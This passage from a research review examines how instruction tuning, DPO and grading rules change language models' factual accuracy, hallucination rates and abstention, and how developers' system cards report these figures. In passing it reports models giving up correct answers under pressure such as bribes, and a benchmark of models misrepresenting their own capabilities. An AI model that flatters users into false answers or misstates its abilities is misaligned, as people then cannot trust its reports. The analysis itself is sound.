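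*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of knowledge, namely statistics about the US population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a certain age and income. A model scores 0 if it does no better than an uninformed guess and 100 if its probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the survey data. On 94 tasks, the tuned model matched or beat the base model in all five pairs, including Gemma-3-27B.

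This is weak evidence that tuning improves knowledge, because all the models did badly. The best tuned models with public weights averaged 17 or 33 out of 100 on these tasks, depending on the form of the question. On a subset of 63 tasks, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46, which was better than any model tested. Plečko and colleagues conclude that tuning makes no substantial difference, since it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On many tasks both models scored close to zero, so tuning could not have lowered those scores much.

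Tuning also seems to make larger models better at keeping a correct answer under pressure. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers asked questions with one true option and one plausible false one, then repeated them with pressure towards the false option, such as a bribe or an expert's word. On the same questions, base models switched to the false option 23.3% of the time and tuned models 16.3%. Tuning did not reliably help models below 7 billion parameters, and it made some small models much easier to sway. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* found the opposite for false claims from a user, so the result may depend on the models and the kind of pressure.

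De Marez and colleagues used only questions on which both versions already preferred the true option. Their result therefore concerns how firmly a model holds a correct answer, not how many questions it answers correctly. They used only 87 different questions, though each came with several false options and kinds of pressure.

Their explanation fits surprisingly well with the increase in confident errors. They measured a model's preference for the true option by the difference

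log P(true option) − log P(false option).

These differences were spread almost four times as widely in tuned models as in base models, which means that tuned models had much stronger preferences and started further from the point where they would switch. When De Marez and colleagues adjusted for this, the tuned models were no more resistant to pressure than the base models.

A stronger preference for one answer helps a model keep that answer when it is right, but also makes the model more confident when it is wrong. De Marez and colleagues left out questions where a model preferred the false option, so they saw mainly the benefit, while Huang, Li and colleagues measured the harm. De Marez and colleagues warn that a model trained to be less overconfident might be more easily persuaded to give up a correct answer.

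### How the scoring of abstentions changes the ranking

Huang, Li and colleagues count every answer as either correct or incorrect, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer. Their data can also show what happens under other rules. Suppose that a system withholds any answer with less than 95% confidence and counts it as an abstention. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the main table then gives these results:

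| Scoring rule | Base | Tuned | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions, share of questions correct | 55.3% | 45.6% | Base |
| Abstentions, share of all questions correct | 6.3% | 22.4% | Tuned |
| Abstentions, share of given answers correct | 97.4% | 89.3% | Base |
| Abstentions, 1 point per correct answer, −1 per error | 1,368 | 4,400 | Tuned |
| Abstentions, 1 point per correct answer, −19 per error | 684 | −6,328 | Base |

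The higher-scoring model switches from each row to the next, although neither model's answers change. The two models tie when the penalty is 6.4 points per error. The other four pairs tie at penalties between 1.4 and 6.1 points.

The threshold should depend on the penalty. A model with confidence c gains c − (1 − c)p points on average by answering, if its confidence is well calibrated. It should therefore answer whenever

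c > p/(1 + p).

A threshold of 95% is right for a penalty of 19, but the tuned model scores very badly at that penalty because its confidence is unreliable. For a penalty of 1, the threshold should be 50%. The base model would then answer many more questions, and most of the extra answers should gain points because its confidence is well calibrated. The fourth row of the table therefore understates what the base model could score. A fair test with abstentions would choose a suitable threshold for each model, using questions outside the test.

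Telling a model to abstain when unsure may not work. When Huang, Li and colleagues told a tuned model to reply "I do not know" unless it was confident, the instruction removed only 5.6% of its confident errors but about a third of its confident correct answers.

The contest that Khalil and Mourad entered rewards abstention in another way. Almost 20% of its questions have no correct answer, such as where a living person died. A system earns 1 point for leaving such a question blank and 0 for answering it. The organisers' example system, which scored 0.296 overall, never left a question blank and so earned nothing on these questions. Khalil and Mourad had the base model first judge whether the person was alive, which raised its score on places of death by 0.03.

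In this test, a blank means that no answer exists, but a model can also leave a question blank because it does not know the answer. If the question is about the death of someone who is still alive, a blank gets full marks in either case. Some of a model's score for factual recall may therefore come from facts it did not know. This affects comparisons between base and tuned models if one of them leaves more questions blank.

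In practice, rules like these matter less for base models because many comparisons leave them out. Plečko and colleagues put only tuned models with public weights on their main leaderboard and compared them with base models in an appendix. They could not make that comparison for Phi-4, because Microsoft had withheld the base version over safety concerns, or for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI gives outsiders access only to the finished product. Researchers can therefore test mostly pairs of open models of modest size. The largest pairs in the tests above have about 70 billion parameters, so only the developers of the strongest commercial models can measure how much tuning changes those models' recall.

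## Training experiments on why tuning changes factual accuracy

Comparing released models can't show why Gemma-3-27B lost much of its factual recall in tuning and Gemma-2-27B lost very little. Some researchers have instead tuned base models themselves, changing one part of the training each time. Their results, mostly scored by software, point to three causes of lower accuracy: training on facts the model doesn't know, rewards that favour longer answers, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know".

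### More accurate training text, less accurate models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B to write short biographies, training it on biographies of 500 people and testing it on the 183 people from the FActScore study. The base model wrote the training biographies, either from memory or with retrieved documents. Retrieval raised the base model's FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%, so the biographies written with retrieval seemed to be the better training material.

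| Model | FActScore | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base, with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on text from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on text from retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, text from memory ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval preferred to memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate text made the model less accurate. The difference was only 2.2 points with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which could be chance with 183 biographies, but 18 points with direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO model trained to prefer retrieval-style text wrote 11 more unsupported facts per biography than the SFT model trained on the same kind of text, and slightly fewer supported ones.

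Lin, Gao and colleagues think the cause is that the retrieved documents contained facts the base model didn't know. Suppose a training biography gives an obscure politician's exact date of birth. Training makes the model more likely to produce that date, which doesn't help on the test because the politician isn't in it. But the model can also learn to give exact dates of birth for other people, and it doesn't know the correct date for most obscure people.

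The scoring program, FActScore, may have affected these results. The researchers used it both to choose the training pairs for the best DPO model and to grade that model, so the model could have learned to score well on FActScore as well as to be accurate. They also used the version of the program that scored PerplexityAI, a system with web search, 10 points below the human raters. If that version scores similar text too low, it may exaggerate the drop to 23.5%, though it probably doesn't account for all of it.

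They then tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 varied requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. With five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 53.1% on biographies. SFT on human-written answers lowered this to 44.7%, and SFT on the base model's own answers lowered it to 48.5%.

The drop in accuracy from 53.1% is partly due to longer answers. The base model averaged 15.3 supported and 13.5 unsupported facts per biography, while the model trained on human answers averaged 21.1 supported and 26.8 unsupported. It gave about 19 more facts per biography, and only 30% of the additional facts were supported. The base model was given five example biographies, which probably kept its answers short, while the tuned models were given none.

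Comparing the two tuned models is fairer, and the one trained on the base model's own answers scored 4 points higher. Its lead was similar on fact-based requests from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions (42.0% against 38.6%). The model trained on human answers scored slightly higher on a third set, FAVA (54.4% against 53.3%).

### Varying the share of unknown facts

In FLAME, the two kinds of training text could differ in style as well as in how many unknown facts they contained. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues isolated the effect of unknown facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They trained Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", with answers from the Wikidata database.

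Before training, the researchers asked the base model each question with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact "unknown" if every answer was wrong, as happened for 36% of the questions. They called it "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some of them.

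They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The table gives test accuracy for three training sets, each containing a single kind of fact. Early stopping ended training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data.

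| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known questions wrong, although before training it had answered them correctly with every prompt. Training on the other two sets did almost no harm. Training worked best with facts the model only sometimes recalled, which suggests that SFT can make existing knowledge easier to use.

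Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a formula to results from all their mixed training sets. If K is the number of known training facts the model has learned to reproduce, U the number of unknown ones, and N the size of the set, then

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/N − 8.3 × U/N,

in percentage points. Learning an unknown fact therefore does slightly more harm than learning a known one does good. On seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, the effects had the same signs but were less than half as large (+3.2 and −3.0).

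The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so the harm appeared late in training. With early stopping, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. Developers often train for only a few passes, so ordinary tuning probably does less damage than the 50-pass training did.

### Learned guessing or damaged memory

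Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that this result comes mainly from damage to stored facts. The usual explanation is that the model learns to guess. They first reproduced the effect on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. Their main example is the smaller Qwen model. Its accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

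To separate the two explanations, the researchers taught the model which countries made-up places belonged to. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no prior knowledge of either kind, so if it were simply learning to guess, both should reduce its accuracy by similar amounts. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on known facts had dropped 10.3 points from its peak with the city-like names and 2.1 points with the codes. After a million new facts, the drop was 39 points with the names and no more than 4 with the codes.

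Their explanation is that a model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly it represents the two names. Names that were part city-like and part code caused intermediate damage, as this explanation predicts.

The experiment is good evidence of interference but doesn't rule out learned guessing. A model might learn to guess only when it sees a strange code, and that habit would not affect questions about Milan. The test also covered only facts the model knew before training. A habit of guessing should do the most harm on questions the model can't answer, where it could otherwise abstain or leave out a detail. Many of the claims in FLAME's biographies probably involve facts the model doesn't know, so both mechanisms may contribute to the errors there.

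### Wrong words borrowed from the tuning data

If interference is the cause, some wrong answers should come from the tuning data. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) looked for this by comparing full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains far fewer. For a weight matrix with d rows and d columns, LoRA keeps the matrix fixed and trains two thin ones, of sizes d × r and r × d, whose product is added to it. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the two thin matrices together contain 0.4% as many numbers as the original.

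Four expert raters marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or not useful. A text search found about 72% of the marked phrases in the tuning data. The raters then read the matching examples and judged whether the model had borrowed from them. They traced 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully fine-tuned models to the tuning data, compared with 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models.

One model gave a wrong answer when asked for the longest and shortest words in English. The raters traced parts of the answer to two training examples, one about the longest basketball tournament and one about the smallest atom. Another model, asked what causes the northern lights, described where to see them, as one of its training examples did.

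These percentages are shares of the hallucinated phrases and don't measure how often either kind of model made things up. The raters' judgement of the source is also uncertain, because a large dataset will contain many phrases by coincidence. A stronger test would be to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and check whether the error disappears.

Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the overall accuracy of answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Alpaca and Tulu are public sets of tuning examples.

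| Model and tuning data | Factuality, full fine-tuning | Factuality, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, 1,000 Tulu examples | 2.57 | 3.76 |
| Llama-2-13B, 326,000 Tulu examples | 3.33 | 4.05 |
| Llama-2-70B, 326,000 Tulu examples | 3.75 | 4.43 |
| Mistral-7B, 52,000 Alpaca examples | 1.20 | 4.29 |

The Mistral result looks like a failed training run. The fully fine-tuned model scored only 1.77 for clarity, so its answers must have been barely readable. Both methods used the same learning rate, and a rate that suits LoRA can be too high for full fine-tuning. The learning rate may also explain part of the other gaps.

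LoRA may also protect a model's knowledge mainly by learning less. Kaplan and colleagues trained on their unknown facts using LoRA and other methods that limit how much the weights change. Accuracy on known facts was between 78% and 84% with all of these methods, close to the 78% after full fine-tuning.

### Rewards that favour longer answers

Preference training can add errors even when the training data contains no new facts, if the reward favours detail. Lin, Gao and colleagues trained their 70B model with SFT on human answers, followed by one round of standard DPO. The SFT model graded its own answers on how well they followed the request, and DPO trained it towards the ones it graded highest. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 72.9% of the time. Answers became 64% longer on AlpacaEval and 22% longer on biographies.

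| Test | FActScore | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7% → 42.3% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Fact-based AlpacaEval requests | 38.6% → 41.6% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
| FAVA | 54.4% → 52.9% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |

Answers contained more unsupported facts on all three tests, but also more supported ones. Of the net added facts, about 30% were supported on biographies, 53% on the AlpacaEval requests and 87% on FAVA. Rewarding detail did the most harm on biographies, many of which are about obscure people. On FAVA, there were seven more supported facts per answer and one more unsupported one.

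SFT on long answers can have a similar effect. Ghosh and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 mostly long, expert answers, and then on a version that GPT-4 had shortened. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on the long answers went state by state, deriving Oregon from the Orinoco river and Idaho from the Idaho potato. The model trained on the short answers was also wrong, but made far fewer claims. On average, GPT-4 rated models trained on the shorter answers higher for factuality and helpfulness, though their answers had less depth.

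### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train models out of admitting when they don't know an answer, because most tests reward guessing. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument starts with the base model. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, and count a statement as "valid" if the base model gives it more than a certain probability. If this method misclassifies a share m of the statements, then the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

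2m − V/E − δ,

where V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny, and δ is usually small after pretraining. Without any pattern to birthdays, a model can't recognise the right date for someone it has barely read about, so m is large. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

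The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors. It extends an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

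Tuning could teach a model to avoid these errors by abstaining. But on a test that gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by such scores will therefore end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising abstention, because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little influence.

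An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how large the effect of grading can be. They took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". These are the results with early stopping, calculated as shares of all test questions:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Incorrect | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
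| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

A leaderboard that counts correct answers would rank the first model higher, even though it makes 2.5 times as many errors. Longer training also did almost no further damage when the label was "I don't know".

The argument about grading incentives is plausible, but measuring their effect would require training the same model under both grading rules. Not all rewards in tuning favour guessing. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the model ended up hedging even on simple questions.

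### Tuning for accuracy and what it costs

FLAME is also the name of a tuning method that Lin, Gao and colleagues designed to avoid these problems. A model first sorts requests into those that need factual answers and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For factual requests, SFT uses the base model's own answers instead of human-written ones. DPO then uses two kinds of preference pairs, one ranked by how well the answers follow the request and the other by the share of claims that a fact-checking program accepts.

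| 70B model | FActScore, biographies | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate against standard tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, DPO for factuality only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training only for factuality made answers shorter and less helpful. FLAME removed fewer unsupported facts but did not measurably reduce helpfulness, since its win rate of 51.2% on 805 requests is indistinguishable from 50%. Part of its gain in factuality came from giving less detail about obscure people such as the actress Marianne McAndrew.

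Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, proposed a simpler method called F-DPO. GPT-4o mini labels each answer in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also changes the loss for pairs with one answer of each kind. Standard DPO minimises −log σ(βm), where m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training, and β is a constant. F-DPO minimises

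−log σ(β(m − λ)),

so the model must favour the factual answer by a much larger margin before the loss becomes small. The researchers set λ to 100.

The experiments started from seven models that were already instruction-tuned, so the results apply to further tuning. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the table gives the share that scored below 5.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
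|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Standard DPO raised the rate for five of the seven models. F-DPO gave a lower rate than standard DPO for all seven, but Gemma-2-2B's rate was lowest with no further training.

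These figures probably overstate the gain in factual accuracy. GPT-4o mini labelled the training data and also graded the test, which came from the same dataset. Its "factuality" score also covers more than facts. It gave 9 out of 10 to an answer that declined to help break a government agency's encryption and 1 to an answer that agreed, with the explanation that the second answer promoted illegal and unethical acts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

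On AlpacaEval, which wasn't in F-DPO's training data, the rates hardly changed. They were already below 5% for every model except the smallest, whose rate fell from 11% to 9%. Qwen3-8B, which had improved the most on the researchers' own test, got slightly worse on AlpacaEval, from 1.7% to 3.0%. Its helpfulness score there also fell, from 8.21 to 8.00, while the other models' scores stayed level or rose.

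Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to protect known facts during SFT. In the first, self-distillation, they saved a copy of the model early in training and penalised later versions for moving away from its output probabilities. In the second, they trained only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. They tested both on Qwen 2.5-1.5B with 15,000 examples from Alpaca.

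| Training | Accuracy on known facts | AlpacaEval preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Self-distillation did not reduce helpfulness, and training only the attention layers reduced it by about 3 points compared with standard SFT. The damage from standard SFT was small to begin with, at 2.5 points below the base model. These results come from one small model, so larger ones may respond differently.

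### Tuning on scientific text

If tuning on unknown facts harms accuracy, tuning on research papers should be risky, since they contain many such facts. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared seven science-tuned models with the general models they were tuned from, most of which were already instruction-tuned. In their test, SciFactCheck, models must write a 200-word paragraph, followed by references, on each of 2,500 scientific concepts.

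OpenFActScore checked the paragraphs against survey papers. Scores fell by 5 to 7 points in the four Qwen pairs and by 2 points in the Llama pair, and barely changed in the two Tulu pairs. The reference score, which counts how many cited publications exist, fell in all seven pairs.

The evidence about references is much stronger than the evidence about paragraphs. A person checked 115 citations by hand and agreed with the program on 90% of them. For the paragraphs, annotators judged 958 claims from two general models, and OpenFActScore's agreement with them was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.05). The annotators agreed with each other on only 72% of claims, with a kappa of 0.30. If OpenFActScore's mistakes were random, the drop in the Qwen pairs could be an underestimate. The drop could also have a cause other than accuracy, for example wording that differs more from the survey papers.

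Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the developers used different data and methods, so the study can't identify a cause. One possible cause is training on facts the models didn't already know. Another is that these developers trained on the text of papers and did little to preserve skills such as citing real sources.

### Which steps help and which harm

SFT and preference training each raised accuracy in some of these experiments and lowered it in others, so neither is harmful in itself. The training answers and the reward seem to matter more than the method. The best-supported harm comes from long SFT on facts new to the model, which lowered accuracy on facts it had already learned. This was found in four base models, using answer keys to measure accuracy. There is also fairly good evidence that rewarding detail adds errors, but whether the extra detail is worth having depends on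 how much the model has learned about the subject.

The most promising steps are to use SFT on facts the model can already recall at least some of the time, train it to answer "I don't know" for the rest, and rank preference pairs partly by accuracy. But FLAME's best 70B model still scored 47.9% on biographies, below the 53.1% its base model reached with five examples. The tuned model gave more supported facts per biography, 25.9 compared with 15.3, so a reader who wants information might still choose it.

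## Factual accuracy as reported by developers and by the models themselves

Outsiders cannot access the base versions of the strongest commercial models, so most public information about the accuracy of those models comes from system cards, which companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Another source is a model's confidence in its own answers, measured by the probability it assigns to an answer or by the confidence stated in its output. Both sources can be useful evidence of accuracy, but they reveal little about whether tuning reduces errors.

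### What the system cards measure

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra's responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little reasoning. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't name the grader or give the number of conversations.

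OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a test that used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use and had a language model with web access grade the answers. By October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed only the user-flagged test under hallucinations.

Anthropic relies more on public tests with answer keys. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported a SimpleQA Verified score of 72.1%, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

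| Model | Questions | Grading | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | Representative ChatGPT prompts | Language model with web access | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Conversations with errors flagged by users | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Public factual tests | Reference answers | Earlier Claude models |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Public factual tests | Reference answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro and competitors |

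None of these comparisons includes a base model. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI paired each new model with the release it replaced, such as GPT-4o with gpt-5-main. Two releases can differ in their pretraining, tuning and tools, so a fall in errors from one to the next can't be attributed to tuning. In the Astra card, the table rows labelled "Base Model" refer to the finished model without an added policy on when to ask for the user's approval.

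The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4 before and after tuning with RLHF. On TruthfulQA, which tests only common misconceptions, the base version did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the tuned version did much better.

### Checking the grader against people

OpenAI checked the grading model used for the GPT-5 system card by having people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more of the real errors than the people did.

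That conclusion is plausible, since GPT-5 also found many errors that annotators had missed in Cecil and Freedman's medical study. But OpenAI was judging its own grader, and the 75% figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. The sample was probably also unusual. The website Aigazine reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect in the later GPT-5.2 tests. If the grader flagged about 1% of a random sample, people would have had to flag about a quarter of the claims to disagree with it on 25%. So either the sample contained many claims that the grader had already flagged, or the people were far stricter than the grader.

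Grader mistakes matter when error rates are small. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, it will report an error rate of about 1% for a model that makes no errors. An agreement rate of 75% can't rule this out. To do so, OpenAI would need to report separately how often people overturned the grader's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

### Prompts that earlier models got wrong

Using conversations that users flagged makes the test harder, but it can also favour the new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10 of every 100 prompts wrong, 5 of them the same. If the test consists of the old model's 10 failures, the old model will fail all 10 and the new one only 5, although the two are equally accurate. OpenAI also measures how often a model repeats the flagged error. The new model would look even better on that measure, because when both models get a prompt wrong, they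 may make different errors.

The bias would be small if most of the conversations came from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the questions would then not have been chosen for errors made by either of the compared models. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of "prior models".

The test also contains only errors that a user noticed. If a new model made fewer obvious errors and more believable ones, its score on these conversations could improve while its overall accuracy stayed the same. OpenAI's grader might catch the believable errors, but the prompts most likely to cause them would be missing from the test.

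OpenAI warns that the absolute rates in this test are much higher than in normal use. Representative prompts are better for estimating how often ordinary users will see an error, but many are easy, so most models do well on them and differ little. Results differ again for prompts about medicine or law. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, but only 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations flagged by users. Both figures are relative, so a 52.5% reduction could be a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 1% to just under 0.5%.

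### Claims, answers and search

The GPT-5.2 figures show how much the unit of counting matters. These are the error rates that Aigazine reports for the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

If each claim in a GPT-5.2 answer had a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer would need about seven claims to have a 5.8% chance of containing an error:

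1 − (1 − 0.008)^7.4 ≈ 0.058.

Real answers probably contain more claims than that, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers and the second row counts only major errors. A company can truthfully advertise either 0.8% or 5.8%, and a reader who doesn't know the unit could easily compare one company's error rate per claim with another's error rate per answer.

The size of the improvement also depends on whether the error rate is measured by claim or by answer. GPT-5.2's error rate was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's by claim and 34% lower by answer. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27% and 21%.

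The share of answers with an error also depends on length. OpenAI corrects for length in its health tests by taking points off long answers, but describes no such correction for hallucinations. In the clinical test HealthBench Professional, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, compared with 3,228 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models' answers to the flagged conversations were also similar in length, length is probably not the main reason for Astra's lower error rate.

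Search access can change which model looks better. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a second set of OpenAI's figures, reported by Mashable, in which the average hallucination rate was 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's rate was lower when it could browse the web. Aigazine's lower figures therefore probably describe the models with browsing. If so, GPT-5.1 hallucinated less often than GPT-5 when neither could browse, but more often when both could.

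A model that can search may find a fact it never learned, and its errors then come partly from using poor sources or misreading them. Closed-book tests, like those in Anthropic's cards, are better evidence of what a model recalls. But the error rate with browsing is more relevant to someone who always uses a chatbot with search turned on.

### Two hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra

Astra's best-known accuracy figure is the 4.2% that OpenAI reported on an "internal hallucination benchmark" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI lists 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and gives no score for any other company's model.

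The figure changed twice after publication. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that archived copies of the page showed 4.2% in the early afternoon of September 3 and 2% by 5:20 p.m. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI later restored both original numbers. Astra's rate was therefore first 66% lower than Sol's, then 79% lower, then 66% lower again. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is about as large as the 4.2% itself.

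Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 2 points, and a second run could easily give 2%. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be less than half a point, and chance would be unlikely to explain a difference that large.

The 4.2% is probably the rate at which the model makes false statements about its own abilities, such as claiming access to a tool it doesn't have, so the benchmark may not measure accuracy about the world. OpenAI lists the benchmark under "Alignment", next to tests of whether the model breaks rules. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which is close to the 2.9 ratio between 12.2%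 and 4.2%. News reports called the 4.2% simply the hallucination rate.

Outside testers got a very different number. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the model on AA-Omniscience at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so 51% doesn't mean that half of Astra's answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues used much the same measure to compare base and tuned models.

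An older example shows how much the possible rates can differ. Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models in the post that announced their theory of hallucination. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Incorrect | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention | 1% | 52% |
| Incorrect, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
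| Incorrect, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The newer model gives slightly fewer correct answers than the older one but makes about a third as many errors. The last three percentages in its column (26%, 54% and 33%) all count errors, and any of them could be called its hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis also found that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's, which is enough to work out a minimum for the fall in errors. If Sol answered a share a of the questions correctly, the two models' errors as shares of all questions were

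Sol: 0.92 × (1 − a), Astra: 0.51 × (0.96 − a).

For any value of a, Astra made at least 44% fewer errors than Sol. This outside result supports OpenAI's general statement that Astra is the more accurate model. The improvement came more from abstaining than from answering more questions correctly. When Sol couldn't give the right answer, it abstained about 8% of the time, compared with about 49% for Astra.

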